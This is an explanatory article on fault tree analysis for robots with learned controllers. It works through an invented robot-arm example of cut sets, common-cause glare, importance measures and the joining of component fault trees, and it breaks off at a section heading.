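# Fault tree analysis for robots with learned controllers: composing risk models and testing their assumptions

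## What a fault tree is and what a learned controller is

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how failures of a system's parts combine to cause one harmful event, and how probable that event is. The analyst writes the harmful event at the top of a diagram, identifies what could directly cause it, does the same for each cause, and stops at failures simple enough to be assigned a probability. Engineers have used the method since the early 1960s on missiles, reactors, aircraft and cars.

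In a robot with a learned controller, a neural network is trained to turn camera images and other sensor readings into movement. The network has no contacts to corrode or bearings to wear out. Defining what counts as a failure of the network takes some thought, and assigning a probability to that failure takes more.

### Origins and uses

Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, credits the method to H. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, working with A. Mearns around 1961. The US Air Force wanted an evaluation of the launch control system of its Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile, and the chief worry was a launch that nobody had ordered. Bell's report came out in September 1962. About a year later, Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* divided the work among the missile's contractors. In its worked example, an inadvertent launch means at least that the silo cover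 has come off and the first stage has ignited. The plan called for the probability of such a launch, a list of the failures that contributed too much to it, and changes to the design.

Boeing began using fault trees on commercial aircraft around 1966, according to Ericson. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an introduction for managers and designers, mentions the American supersonic transport among the projects that used them. Reactor engineers also adopted the method, but at first only to compare designs, because they had too little failure data to trust an overall figure. That changed with the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, the practice of estimating how likely accidents are and what their consequences would be.

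The study's history illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of fault trees. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) that regulators had long described a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, but the study's draft put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000. The draft also traced most of the risk to ordinary problems such as small pipe breaks and human error, and much less to the catastrophic ruptures that designers had planned for. Critics found flawed calculations and incomplete data, and the regulator partly rejected the study in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island that year involved weaknesses that the study had identified, and the study's reputation recovered.

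*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that early in the Apollo programme someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result was so low that NASA gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the Challenger shuttle in 1986. The FAA, which regulates American civil aviation, began attaching probabilities to system failures in 1982. Its current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, still says that the numbers are meant to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it.

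Fault tree analysis came to cars later. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) calls ISO 26262 the first comprehensive voluntary standard for the safety of vehicle electronics and software, and the standard's guideline volume has an annex on fault trees (ISO, 2012). Similar rules in Europe require manufacturers of factory machinery to determine and document the risks their machines pose. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, notes that fault tree analysis is one accepted way to do this. Ericson lists an industrial robot going astray among the standard applications, though industrial robots at that time mostly repeated programmed motions.

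Analysts use a finished tree to rank causes, compare possible design changes, and investigate accidents. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10 to 20 percent of the basic events contribute significantly to the result, so engineers can spend money on those events and stop spending it on the rest. They also caution that a tree covers only the faults that lead to its top event, and among those only the ones the analyst judged realistic. The analysis therefore treats a fault that nobody thought of as if its probability were zero.

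### The parts of a tree

In 1963 Bell illustrated the method with a household water heater. A smaller heater, with invented numbers, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The **top event** is the harmful event that the tree explains: here, the tank bursts within a given year. A **basic event** is a failure that the tree does not break down further and to which the analyst gives a probability. This tree has three:

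- the thermostat sticks on during the year, so that the water goes on heating (probability 0.01);
- the relief valve has jammed by the time this happens (0.02);
- the pipe that carries away the steam has blocked by the time this happens (0.01).

**Gates** join the events. An OR gate gives an output if any of its inputs occurs, so "the tank cannot vent" is the OR of the jammed valve and the blocked pipe. An AND gate needs all its inputs, so the burst is the AND of "the thermostat sticks" and "the tank cannot vent". A voting gate needs at least *k* of its *n* inputs. Ruijters and Stoelinga use one for a computer that stops working when two of its three memory units fail.

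If the three failures have nothing to do with one another, the arithmetic is short. The tank can vent only if the valve and the pipe are both clear, which has probability 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702. So it cannot vent with probability 0.0298, and

P(burst) = 0.01 × 0.0298 = 0.000298,

or about three heaters in ten thousand each year. Larger trees need more bookkeeping, which starts from a list of the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event (the minimal cut sets).

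*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) distinguishes a fixed probability, which suits a condition that either holds or does not, from a failure rate λ, which suits a part that can fail at any moment. With a constant rate and no repair, the probability that the part has failed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). A thermostat with a rate of 0.01 per year has about a 1 percent chance of failing in its first year and a 9.5 percent chance of failing within ten. Each of these numbers applies to a unit of exposure, such as a year, a flight hour or a launch, and analysts have to convert numbers to the same unit before multiplying them.

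### Controllers that come from training

A controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In a conventional robot, engineers write the controller as explicit rules and equations. A **learned policy** is a controller, usually a neural network, whose mapping from observations to actions comes from training. Training sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

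One way to set the network's weights is imitation. People steer the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's action at each moment. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's output for each recorded image is close to the recorded action. The recordings don't constrain what the network does in scenes unlike any of them, and small errors can lead to such scenes. If an arm drifts a centimetre off the demonstrated path, the network receives images of a position that no demonstration covered, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the expected loss from these errors can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task.

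Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The robot, or more often a simulated copy of it, tries actions, and a formula written by engineers scores the results. Training makes actions that led to high scores more frequent. The resulting policy is only as good as the formula and the simulator. If the formula rewards speed but has no term for distance from people, nothing in training favours keeping a distance. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the policy may brake too late.

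A **vision-language-action model** is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot demonstrations. For RT-2, released in 2023, Google DeepMind divided each component of the arm's movement into 256 steps and gave each step a token, the unit in which language models produce text. This lets one network learn from both kinds of data and output movements much as it would output sentences. Developers hope that a single policy can carry out many instructions with objects that were not in the demonstrations. The robot's movement also depends on how the instruction is worded.

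A learned controller's weights do not wear out, and the file that stores them is the same after a year of operation. Other parts of the robot do age, and a scratched lens can spoil the images that reach the network, but the policy's own errors depend on how well its training matches the current situation. A policy that mistakes a glossy black glove for part of the workbench is as likely to do so on its first day as on its thousandth.

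How often the policy fails therefore depends on how often it meets the situations that it handles badly:

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation),

where the sum runs over all the situations the robot may meet. Take an invented robot that unloads a dishwasher and breaks one stemmed glass in ten but only one other item in ten thousand. If stemmed glasses make up 1 percent of the load, it breaks about 0.11 percent of what it handles. In a household that gives dinner parties, where they make up 20 percent, it breaks about 2 percent, some eighteen times as much, with identical weights.

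Conventional software does not wear out either, and safety engineers have long been uneasy about giving it a failure probability. Van Eikema Hommes points to the aviation software standard DO-178C as a model for grading software by the severity of the harm it could cause rather than by probability. An engineer can read a conventional program to find the faulty line but can't read the weights of a large network that way, so developers tend to go back to counting failures in tests.

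### Why anyone wants to build the model from pieces

A robot on a factory floor may have an arm from one company, cameras from another, a safety scanner from a third and a policy from a fourth, and the firm that installs it may have made none of them. Each supplier knows how its own part fails. The Minuteman missile programme had the same problem. Under Boeing's plan, seven contractors each drew fault trees for the equipment they supplied, and an integrating contractor checked that the trees were compatible and joined them into trees for the whole weapon. The contractors' representatives met monthly. Suppliers could mark data as proprietary, and the integrator would then keep it out of the published reports. A company that supplies a learned policy may want the same protection for its training data.

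The other reason is that nobody can run the whole machine long enough to measure such low failure rates. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the usual calculation in aviation. A target of one accident in ten million hours is divided among perhaps a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, which leaves each condition a limit of one in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a thousand machines running day and night would need more than a century to produce a single expected event. Reactor regulators faced the same problem in the 1970s, when their staff proposed a goal of one in ten million for any single accident scenario. Wellock remarks that confirming it would have taken generations of operation.

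Failures of individual parts are easier to observe than the accident they lead to, because they happen more often. In the water heater example, a thermostat sticks about once every hundred heater-years on average, while a heater bursts about once every 3,400. An analyst who has measured the thermostat, the valve and the pipe separately can multiply the results to estimate how often heaters burst, without waiting for a burst. Separate pieces also appeal to robot developers, who would like to replace only one piece of the risk model when they replace the policy.

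### Two assumptions under the arithmetic

The multiplication is valid only if the basic events are **independent**, meaning that one event happening does not change the probability of another. The general rule for an AND gate, which Jahanian gives before the simplified one, is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose the heater is in a town with hard water, where limescale both makes thermostats stick and clogs the venting. If half of the heaters with a stuck thermostat also cannot vent, the probability of a burst is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, about seventeen times the earlier figure, even if each part's own failure rate is unchanged.

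Errors of this kind can be enormous. Five redundant parts that each fail once in a thousand demands will, if independent, all fail together once in a thousand trillion. Wellock describes a dispute over emergency shutdown systems for reactors in which General Electric put the odds of a failed shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulator's advisory committee, allowed for common causes such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect, and estimated about one in a thousand demands. A shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. In aviation, manufacturers must now show that failures are independent. The FAA counts any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. For a robot, the most obvious candidate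 for a common cause is a camera that feeds both the policy and the component meant to catch the policy's mistakes.

Analysts also assume that the basic events are **fixed** in kind and in probability. Fixed in kind means that the list of things that can go wrong and the meaning of each entry stay the same while the tree is in use. Fixed in probability means that the number assigned to each entry stays the same. A constant failure rate counts as fixed, even though the chance that a given part has failed grows with time.

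Engineers always knew this was an approximation. The Minuteman plan applied three-year failure rates for electronic parts to a ten-year life unless there was evidence against doing so. Boeing's later introduction for aircraft designers notes that an engine fails more often at full power than at idle, and calls for data from conditions as close as possible to real operation. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the nuclear regulator's manual, treats a changed design as a new system that needs its own analysis. With a learned policy, the mix of situations can shift from one month to the next, as it did for the dishwasher robot. Developers may also retrain the network, which could change the list of failures as well as their rates.

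This assumption, that the failure probability is fixed, is separate from whether a frozen network is deterministic. Once training has stopped and the weights no longer change, many networks give the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Others draw random numbers as they choose an action, so the same image can lead to different movements. Even if the dishwasher robot were deterministic, its breakage rate would still rise eighteenfold with the dinner parties, because the rate depends on what arrives in the rack. A policy that draws random numbers at every step could have a constant failure probability, provided that its weights and the mix of situations stay the same.

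## Drawing the tree and finding the minimal cut sets

An analyst starts a fault tree by stating exactly which harm it should explain, called the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen a surprising number of trees with the wrong top event, often because the analyst never checked the definition with the person who wanted the answer. They suggest writing down what counts as success and then defining the top event as a failure to achieve it. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that at least two pumps don't start or don't run that long.

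In this invented example, a robot arm shares a bench with a worker. A learned policy moves the arm using images from a camera above the bench. A second neural network, the monitor, receives the same images and sends a stop signal if the arm is heading for a hand. A laser scanner, which does not use the camera, also sends a stop signal when a person is too close to the moving arm. Either signal applies the arm's brake.

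A usable top event is "in one encounter, the arm strikes the worker harmfully". An encounter is one occasion on which the worker's hand enters the robot's workspace, and a strike is harmful if its force exceeds a limit agreed beforehand. Every probability in the tree then refers to one encounter. Vaguer wording would make the top event hard to identify. Nobody could say whether "the robot is unsafe" had happened on a given day, and "the arm hurts the worker" leaves open whether a light touch counts, and over what period.

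The analyst also has to set the boundary of the system. A fault tree describes one version of a machine under stated conditions, which for the arm means one set of network weights, one top speed and one worker. If the electricity supply lies outside the boundary, the analyst has to make an assumption about it, for example that it is always on. It is good practice to show such assumptions on the tree, so that someone can later replace each one with a fault tree.

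### From the top event down to the basic events

For each event, the analyst now asks what its immediate causes are and joins them with a gate. The handbook advises analysts to "think small". If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water reaches it. An analyst who jumps straight to the water company turning off the supply will miss faults in the valves and pipes in between.

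For the arm to strike the worker, it must move into the space that the hand occupies, and nothing must stop it in time. That calls for an AND gate. Working down from there gives the whole tree:

- **The arm strikes the worker harmfully** (AND)
  - The arm moves into occupied space (OR)
    - P, the policy's own error
    - C, glare blinds the camera
  - Nothing stops the arm (OR)
    - B, the brake fails
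    - No device asks for a stop (AND)
      - S, the scanner fails
      - The monitor does not ask for a stop (OR)
        - M, the monitor misses the movement
        - C, glare blinds the camera

C appears twice, but it is one event. The invented probabilities are:

| Basic event | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| P: the policy moves the arm into occupied space by its own error | 0.01 |
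| M: the monitor misses this | 0.05 |
| C: glare blinds the camera that both networks use | 0.001 |
| S: the scanner fails | 0.001 |
| B: the brake fails | 0.00001 |

When P occurs, the motors carry out the policy's commands correctly. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this a command fault, in which a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. An analyst who looks only for broken parts would leave P out of the tree.

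The 0.05 for M is the probability that the monitor misses a dangerous movement when the policy makes one. The calculation assumes that this probability is the same whichever error the policy makes, which is doubtful if both networks learned from similar images. For C, the tree pessimistically assumes that whenever glare blinds the camera during an encounter, the arm moves into occupied space and the monitor does not respond. If this happened in only some of those encounters, the analyst could add another event for it.

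Robots also have feedback loops, which a fault tree cannot contain. The camera image affects the arm's movement, and the movement changes the next image. An analyst who followed the causes around this loop would find the arm's failure among its own causes. The handbook's remedy is to cut the loop by tracing a bad signal from another system only to that system's internal failures.

The tree should go deep enough to expose anything that two branches share, but no deeper than the available data allow. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts more often go too deep than not deep enough. They point out that one could divide a valve into more than a hundred parts, most of which have no failure data. Dividing a policy into its layers or neurons would be worse, because a developer can count the encounters in which the policy errs but has no failure rate for a neuron.

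One of the handbook's usual ground rules is not to model conditions a component wasn't designed for, unless the analyst can justify an exception. Following that rule would be dangerous here, because if the camera's data sheet excludes direct sunlight, an analyst could leave out C, which accounts for most of the risk.

### The structure function

One line of Boolean algebra expresses the whole tree. Let each letter equal 1 if its event occurs and 0 if it does not, and write ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". Then

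top = (P ∨ C) ∧ (((M ∨ C) ∧ S) ∨ B).

This is the tree's **structure function**, which equals 1 for combinations of basic events in which the top event occurs and 0 for all others. Of the 32 combinations of the five events, 17 lead to a strike. If only P and M occur, for example, the function equals 0 because the scanner still stops the arm.

A tree built from AND, OR and voting gates is **coherent**, meaning that an additional failure never repairs the system, so changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Jahanian also requires that each basic event affect the output in at least one combination of events, and that the system work when every part works and fail when every part fails. The arm's tree meets all these conditions.

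Jahanian's example of a non-coherent system is a leaking gas pipe with an isolation valve. If the valve fails to close, gas can collect around an ignition source and explode. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it, and the pipe can burst near another flame if the relief valve sticks. So the isolation valve contributes to the second explosion by working correctly. With every failure probability at 0.05, the exact result is 0.0025, and ignoring the condition that the valve has closed raises it to about 0.0026. A robot arm could pose the same problem if it stopped while pressing a hand against the bench, because a working brake would then keep the hand trapped. The tree here leaves out that case because its top event covers only strikes.

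### Deriving the minimal cut sets

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. The arm has 17 cut sets, most of which include events that aren't needed to cause it. A **minimal cut set** is one that no longer causes the top event if any event is removed.

To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst multiplies out the structure function as in ordinary algebra. The part about stopping the arm becomes

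(M ∧ S) ∨ (C ∧ S) ∨ B.

Combining each of these three terms with P, and then with C, gives six sets:

{P, M, S}, {P, C, S}, {P, B}, {C, M, S}, {C, S}, {C, B}.

The fifth came out as "C and C and S", which is just "C and S". Two of the others are redundant. Since {C, S} is enough for a strike, {P, C, S} and {C, M, S} add nothing, and the rule of absorption, X ∨ (X ∧ Y) = X, removes them. Four minimal cut sets remain:

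**{P, M, S}, {C, S}, {P, B} and {C, B}.**

Jahanian describes a standard algorithm, MOCUS, that finds the minimal cut sets using a table. It starts with the top event in a single cell and repeatedly replaces gates with their inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay together in one row, while each input of an OR gate gets its own row. When only basic events are left, the algorithm deletes the redundant rows.

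The list shows a weakness in the design. Glare disables the policy and the monitor together, so they are not separate safeguards against a strike. {P, M, S} requires the policy, the monitor and the scanner all to fail, but {C, S} requires only glare and a scanner failure.

An analyst can also find the minimal path sets, which are the smallest sets of events whose absence guarantees safety. The arm has three: {P, C}, {S, B} and {M, C, B}. The second means that a working scanner and a working brake prevent a strike no matter what the two networks do.

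### From cut sets to a probability

If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| {P, M, S} | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 | 0.50 |
| {C, S} | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1.00 |
| {P, B} | 0.01 × 0.00001 | 0.10 |
| {C, B} | 0.001 × 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | 1.61 |

Adding the four cut set probabilities is called the **rare-event approximation**. For a coherent tree with independent events, it never underestimates the probability of failure, but it can overestimate it because it counts an encounter twice if two cut sets occur in it. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, ten independent cut sets have probability 0.1 each, so the sum is 1, which would make failure certain, while the true probability is 0.65. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the approximation accurate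 when most basic events have probabilities below 0.1.

For the arm, splitting the encounters by whether glare occurs gives the exact answer. With glare, a strike needs only S or B, which has probability 0.00100999. Without it, a strike needs P together with either B or both M and S, which has probability 0.000000599995. So

0.001 × 0.00100999 + 0.999 × 0.000000599995 = 0.000001609385,

or about 1.61 in a million again. The approximation is too high by 0.04 percent. It would hold up even for a much worse policy, because every cut set contains S or B, and both are rare. If P were 0.6 and M were 0.5, the sum would still be only 0.1 percent too high.

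At 100 encounters a day and 250 working days a year, 1.61 in a million comes to about 0.04 strikes a year per bench, or about four a year for a company with a hundred such benches.

Calculating each gate from the gates below it, starting at the bottom, works for the water heater's tree but not for this one, because both branches here contain C and so are not independent. The method gives a probability of 0.01099 that the arm moves into occupied space and 0.0000609 that nothing stops it. Multiplying the two gives 0.67 in a million, less than half the true figure.

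An analyst can make the same mistake while drawing the tree by giving one event two names. If the policy's supplier writes "image unusable" and the monitor's supplier writes "camera saturated", the software will treat them as separate events and again calculate 0.67. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend that everyone agree on a naming scheme before construction starts, and warn that renaming events afterwards is difficult and tends to introduce errors. If the analyst leaves glare out of the tree altogether, the result is 0.60.

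### Which events matter most

An event's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing it. For the scanner, this is (0.50 + 1.00) / 1.61, or 93 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because each cut set contains several events. The next two columns give the exact risk if the event never occurred and if it always did.

| Event | Share of the risk | Strikes per million encounters if it never occurs | Strikes per million encounters if it always occurs |
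|---|---|---|---|
| S, scanner fails | 93% | 0.11 | 1,500 |
| C, glare | 63% | 0.60 | 1,010 |
| P, policy's own error | 37% | 1.01 | 61 |
| M, monitor misses | 31% | 1.11 | 11 |
| B, brake fails | 7% | 1.50 | 10,990 |

Comparing the current risk with the "never" column shows the most that an improvement could achieve, which engineers call risk reduction worth. Making the policy flawless would still leave 1.01 strikes per million encounters, whereas a hood that kept all glare off the lens would leave 0.60 and would probably be cheaper.

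Risk achievement worth is the risk in the "always" column divided by the normal risk, and it is useful for decisions about inspection. The brake contributes the smallest share of the risk because it hardly ever fails. But when the arm runs with a broken brake, about one encounter in 91 ends in a strike, nearly 7,000 times the normal risk. Birnbaum's measure is the difference between the last two columns, expressed as a probability. It gives the change in the top event's probability per unit change in the probability of the event being ranked, and the brake ranks first on it.

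Errors in the tree carry over into these rankings. In the version where glare appears under two names, the share that passes through glare drops to about 11 percent, and the hood would not seem worthwhile.

### Binary decision diagrams

Splitting the encounters by whether glare occurs was the first step of a more general method, the **binary decision diagram**. This is a chart of yes-or-no tests, each on one basic event, in which every path ends in 1 if the top event occurs and 0 if it does not.

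Consider a small tree in which the top event occurs if X and Y both occur, or if Z does. The diagram tests X first. If X has not occurred, everything depends on Z. If X has occurred, the diagram tests Y; a yes leads to 1, and a no again leaves everything to Z. Both routes can share a single test of Z, so three tests are enough. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) explains how to read off a probability: give each "yes" line from an event the probability *p* of that event, give each "no" line 1 − *p*, and find the chance of ending at 1. If all three events have probability 0.1, the three routes to 1 have probabilities

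- X and Y: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010
- X, not Y, Z: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009
- not X, Z: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090

which add up to 0.109. The sum is exact, since no two routes can happen at once. The rare-event approximation gives 0.11.

The size of the diagram depends on the order of the tests. For the robot arm, testing C, P, B, S and M in that order takes seven test nodes, while P, M, S, B and C takes nine. In large trees, whether the calculation finishes can depend on the order, and finding the best one is a hard problem. Ruijters and Stoelinga report that decision diagrams are usually faster than multiplying out the structure function, though in the worst case their size grows exponentially with the number of events.

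No known method is fast for every tree. Checking all combinations is easy with five events, but fifty events have more than a thousand trillion combinations. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) proves that calculating the top event's probability is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known method that is always efficient. Cut sets help explain why. Suppose every basic event has the same extremely small probability *ε*. If the top event's probability is close to *ε*³, or a modest multiple of it, the smallest cut set has three events. A method that calculated the probability quickly for every tree would therefore also give the size of the smallest cut set quickly, which is known to be a hard problem.

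Shared events make the calculation difficult. If no event or branch feeds more than one gate, the bottom-up calculation is fast and exact. For large trees with shared events, engineers often use an approximation. Some trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, and the software then drops those with probabilities below a cutoff such as one in a trillion. Stamatelatos and colleagues say the result is generally accurate to two significant figures, which is better than most of the input data. In the arm example, the rare-event sum was off by 0.04 percent, but the risk would be 31 percent higher if the monitor's miss rate were really 0.10.

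### Checking the tree

The tree can be wrong even if the calculation is correct. The handbook recommends comparing the smallest cut sets with the system's diagrams to see whether they would cause the top event, and looking through failure records for anything the tree lacks. Events in the middle of the tree happen often enough to observe, so it also helps to check their predicted rates. By the figures above, the arm should move into occupied space in about 1.1 percent of encounters, and a few days of logs would be enough to check whether that is roughly right. Stamatelatos and colleagues call top-event probabilities of one in a billion or less fictitious and say they generally mean that the analyst has missed more likely causes.

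Software can help with some of these checks. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) introduces a language for asking questions about a fault tree, such as which cut sets remain relevant after a given part has failed, or whether two branches depend on a common basic event. For the arm, such a query would show that the policy's branch and the monitor's branch both depend on C. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) adds probabilities, so an engineer can change one number and see the effect. If the bench stood by a sunny window and glare were ten times as common, the risk would rise to 10.7 in a million.

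Neither language can reveal a shared cause that nobody drew. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2023) points out that people traditionally build fault trees by hand and rely on experts to validate them, which is expensive and prone to human error.

### When is an event in a cut set a cause?

Engineers tend to read a minimal cut set as a list of causes. Before an accident, these are potential causes that together would be enough to produce it. An investigator working after an accident wants to know which of the events that occurred actually caused it. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies a theory by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl to this question. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it, possibly with some other circumstances held fixed.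 The theory has three versions, which differ in what the investigator may hold fixed.

Suppose the arm strikes somebody. The logs show that the policy was already steering towards the hand when glare blinded the camera, and that the scanner had failed. The monitor would have caught the movement if it had received a usable image, and the brake was sound. So P, C and S occurred, and the only minimal cut set among them is {C, S}. All three definitions count the glare and the scanner's failure as causes. They disagree about the policy's error:

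- The *modified* definition lets the investigator hold things fixed only as they actually were. Without the policy's error, the glare would still have sent the arm into the hand, so P is not a cause.
- The *original* definition permits more imagination. The investigator may suppose that there was no glare and yet hold fixed that nothing stopped the arm. In that case the strike depends on the policy's error, which makes P a cause.
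- The *updated* definition adds a test: the strike must still happen if the investigator makes only some of these hypothetical changes. If only the glare disappears, the monitor stops the arm. P fails the test and is not a cause.

The answer can also depend on how the analyst drew the tree. If the arm's tree is redrawn as one OR gate over the four minimal cut sets, its structure function and probabilities stay the same. But "nothing stops the arm" is no longer an event in the tree, so the investigator cannot hold it fixed, and P stops being a cause even under the original definition. Caltais and colleagues regard this dependence as a strength of the theory. An event in the middle of a tree stands for something real that might happen for a reason the analyst overlooked, so it makes sense to consider what would follow.

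They also establish what an investigator can learn from cut sets. Under the original and updated definitions, when all the events in a minimal cut set have occurred, each one is a cause. The modified definition can instead treat backup failures as a joint cause. If glare occurs while the scanner and the brake have both failed, repairing only one of them would not have prevented the strike, because the scanner has to trigger the brake to stop the arm. Under the modified definition, the glare is therefore a cause by itself, while the two equipment failures are a cause only together.

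The modified definition is also the easiest to apply to large trees. Given a record of what failed, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a set of events is a cause, while the check is NP-complete under the other two definitions. The choice of definition could matter more to the policy's supplier than the computing time, since only the original definition, applied to the tree as first drawn, makes the policy's error a cause of this accident.

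## Joining trees made for separate components

One analyst drew the tree for the invented robot arm. If the policy, the monitor, the scanner and the brake each come with their supplier's own fault tree, the installer has to join them. The meaning of the joined tree then needs to follow from the meaning of each piece and how the pieces connect, a property logicians call compositionality.

Whether the pieces compose depends on what the suppliers hand over. Boolean functions always compose. If the policy's supplier writes "moves = P ∨ C", the monitor's supplier writes "silent = M ∨ C", and the installer writes

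strike = moves ∧ ((silent ∧ S) ∨ B),

then substituting the suppliers' functions into the installer's gives the arm's structure function.

The separate probabilities of two events don't always determine how often both happen together. In the invented example, "the arm moves into occupied space" has probability 0.01099 and "the monitor does not ask for a stop" has probability 0.05095. If the two never happened in the same encounter, the risk of a strike would be 0.11 in a million. If the monitor failed every time the policy did, the risk would be 11.1 in a million. The correct risk is 1.61 in a million, which an installer cannot calculate from the two probabilities alone.

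### Parts that share nothing

A **module** is a branch whose basic events appear nowhere else in the tree. An analyst can calculate a module's probability separately, then replace the module with a single basic event that has that probability. In the water heater's tree, "the tank cannot vent" is a module, so a basic event with probability 0.0298 can replace it. Ruijters and Stoelinga cite an algorithm by Dutuit and Rauzy that finds the modules of a large tree, so that software can build a small decision diagram for each one.

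An analyst can also do the reverse and replace a basic event with a tree. *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) defines this step for attack trees, which have the same AND and OR gates as fault trees but show how an attacker's actions achieve a goal. The definition requires the two trees to have no nodes in common. Suppose the scanner's supplier finds that S happens if the scanner's window is dirty (probability 0.0006) or its output relay sticks (0.0004). The installer can put this tree under S, whose probability is still about 0.001.

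*An Algebra of Fault Tolerance* (Rao, 2009) defines a kind of arithmetic for combining parts that share no components and fail independently. A + B is a system that fails if either part fails, like two light bulbs in series, and A × B is a system that fails only if both parts fail, like two bulbs in parallel. Many of the usual rules of arithmetic hold, including A × (B + C) = (A × B) + (A × C), but there is no subtraction or division. Mathematicians call such a structure a **semiring**.

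Rao's rules give, for example, the number of failures that a system is sure to survive, whichever parts fail. This number is zero for a single part. For A + B, it is the smaller of the two parts' numbers, and for A × B, it is their sum plus one. If the arm had an unbreakable brake, the rules would give two, which is wrong because glare and a scanner failure are enough to cause a strike. The error arises because the calculation counts glare in the policy's branch and glare in the monitor's branch as two separate failures.

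Apart from the whole tree, the arm's tree contains no module larger than a single event, because every smaller branch with a gate contains C, which also appears in another branch.

### Component fault trees

Modules follow the way failures spread, so they don't always match the components into which engineers divide a machine. The arm's camera, for example, is one component, but its failure appears in two branches. *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees* (Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel, 2004) proposed dividing the tree by component. A **component fault tree** is a piece of a fault tree that belongs to one component. It has input ports for failures that arrive from other components and output ports for failures it passes on. Mathematically, it is a Boolean function from its inputs and its own basic events to its outputs.

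The arm divides into four of them:

| Component | Input | Own basic events | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | none | C | image unusable = C |
| Policy | image unusable | P | arm moves into occupied space = P ∨ input |
| Monitor | image unusable | M | no stop signal from the monitor = M ∨ input |
| Scanner and brake | no stop signal from the monitor | S, B | nothing stops the arm = (input ∧ S) ∨ B |

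The installer connects the camera's output to both the policy and the monitor, then joins "arm moves into occupied space" and "nothing stops the arm" with an AND gate. Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann (2021), in *ALFRED*, point out that deleting the ports turns any component fault tree back into an ordinary fault tree. Component fault trees therefore can't express anything that ordinary ones can't. Their advantages are practical. For example, Kaiser and colleagues' tool let engineers keep finished components in a library and reuse them.

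Manolios, Siu and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-Based Framework for Analyzing the Safety of System Architectures*, took the library idea further for avionics. Safety engineers there usually draw the tree for the whole system by hand, and a small design change can alter much of it. With their framework, engineers describe only how each component fails and passes failures on. Software then builds the tree from the list of connections, so engineers can compare designs by changing the list. The case study is a model inspired by the Boeing 777's onboard computers. Commercial tools have been slower to adopt the idea. An Ansys help page, *Component Fault Trees (CFT)*, describes the feature in its safety software as a beta version whose cut set calculation is not yet fully qualified.

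In a component fault tree, each component has its own name space, so events with the same name in different components are separate events, whereas in an ordinary fault tree they would be the same event. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) gives the example of two processors that both contain a basic event called E1. The power supply that feeds both processors is a component of its own, connected to each through a port. If the policy's supplier and the monitor's supplier both include an internal event called "glare", the software will therefore treat it as two events, even if the suppliers agreed on the name. For glare to be treated as one event, it has to enter both components through a port.

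Some shared causes have no obvious port. Höfig and colleagues analysed a radio-controlled model car that brakes when an ultrasonic sensor detects an obstacle. One battery powers the car's two sensors, and the braking software runs on a microcontroller. The ports in the model represent data that components exchange, but neither the battery nor the microcontroller exchanges data in that model. Writing battery failures into a sensor's own fault tree would work for this car, but the tree could not be reused in a car with a different battery.

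Höfig and colleagues add a separate kind of link, which means that one component depends on another. If a sensor depends on a battery, for example, software connects every battery failure to every output failure of the sensor through an OR gate. The analyst does not have to work out which battery failure causes which sensor failure. However, this overestimates the risk, since a weak battery might make the sensor miss an obstacle but not raise a false alarm. The analyst still has to decide which links matter for the top event. Höfig and colleagues drew no link from the battery to the engine or the steering, because a car without power stops.

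### Trees generated from contracts

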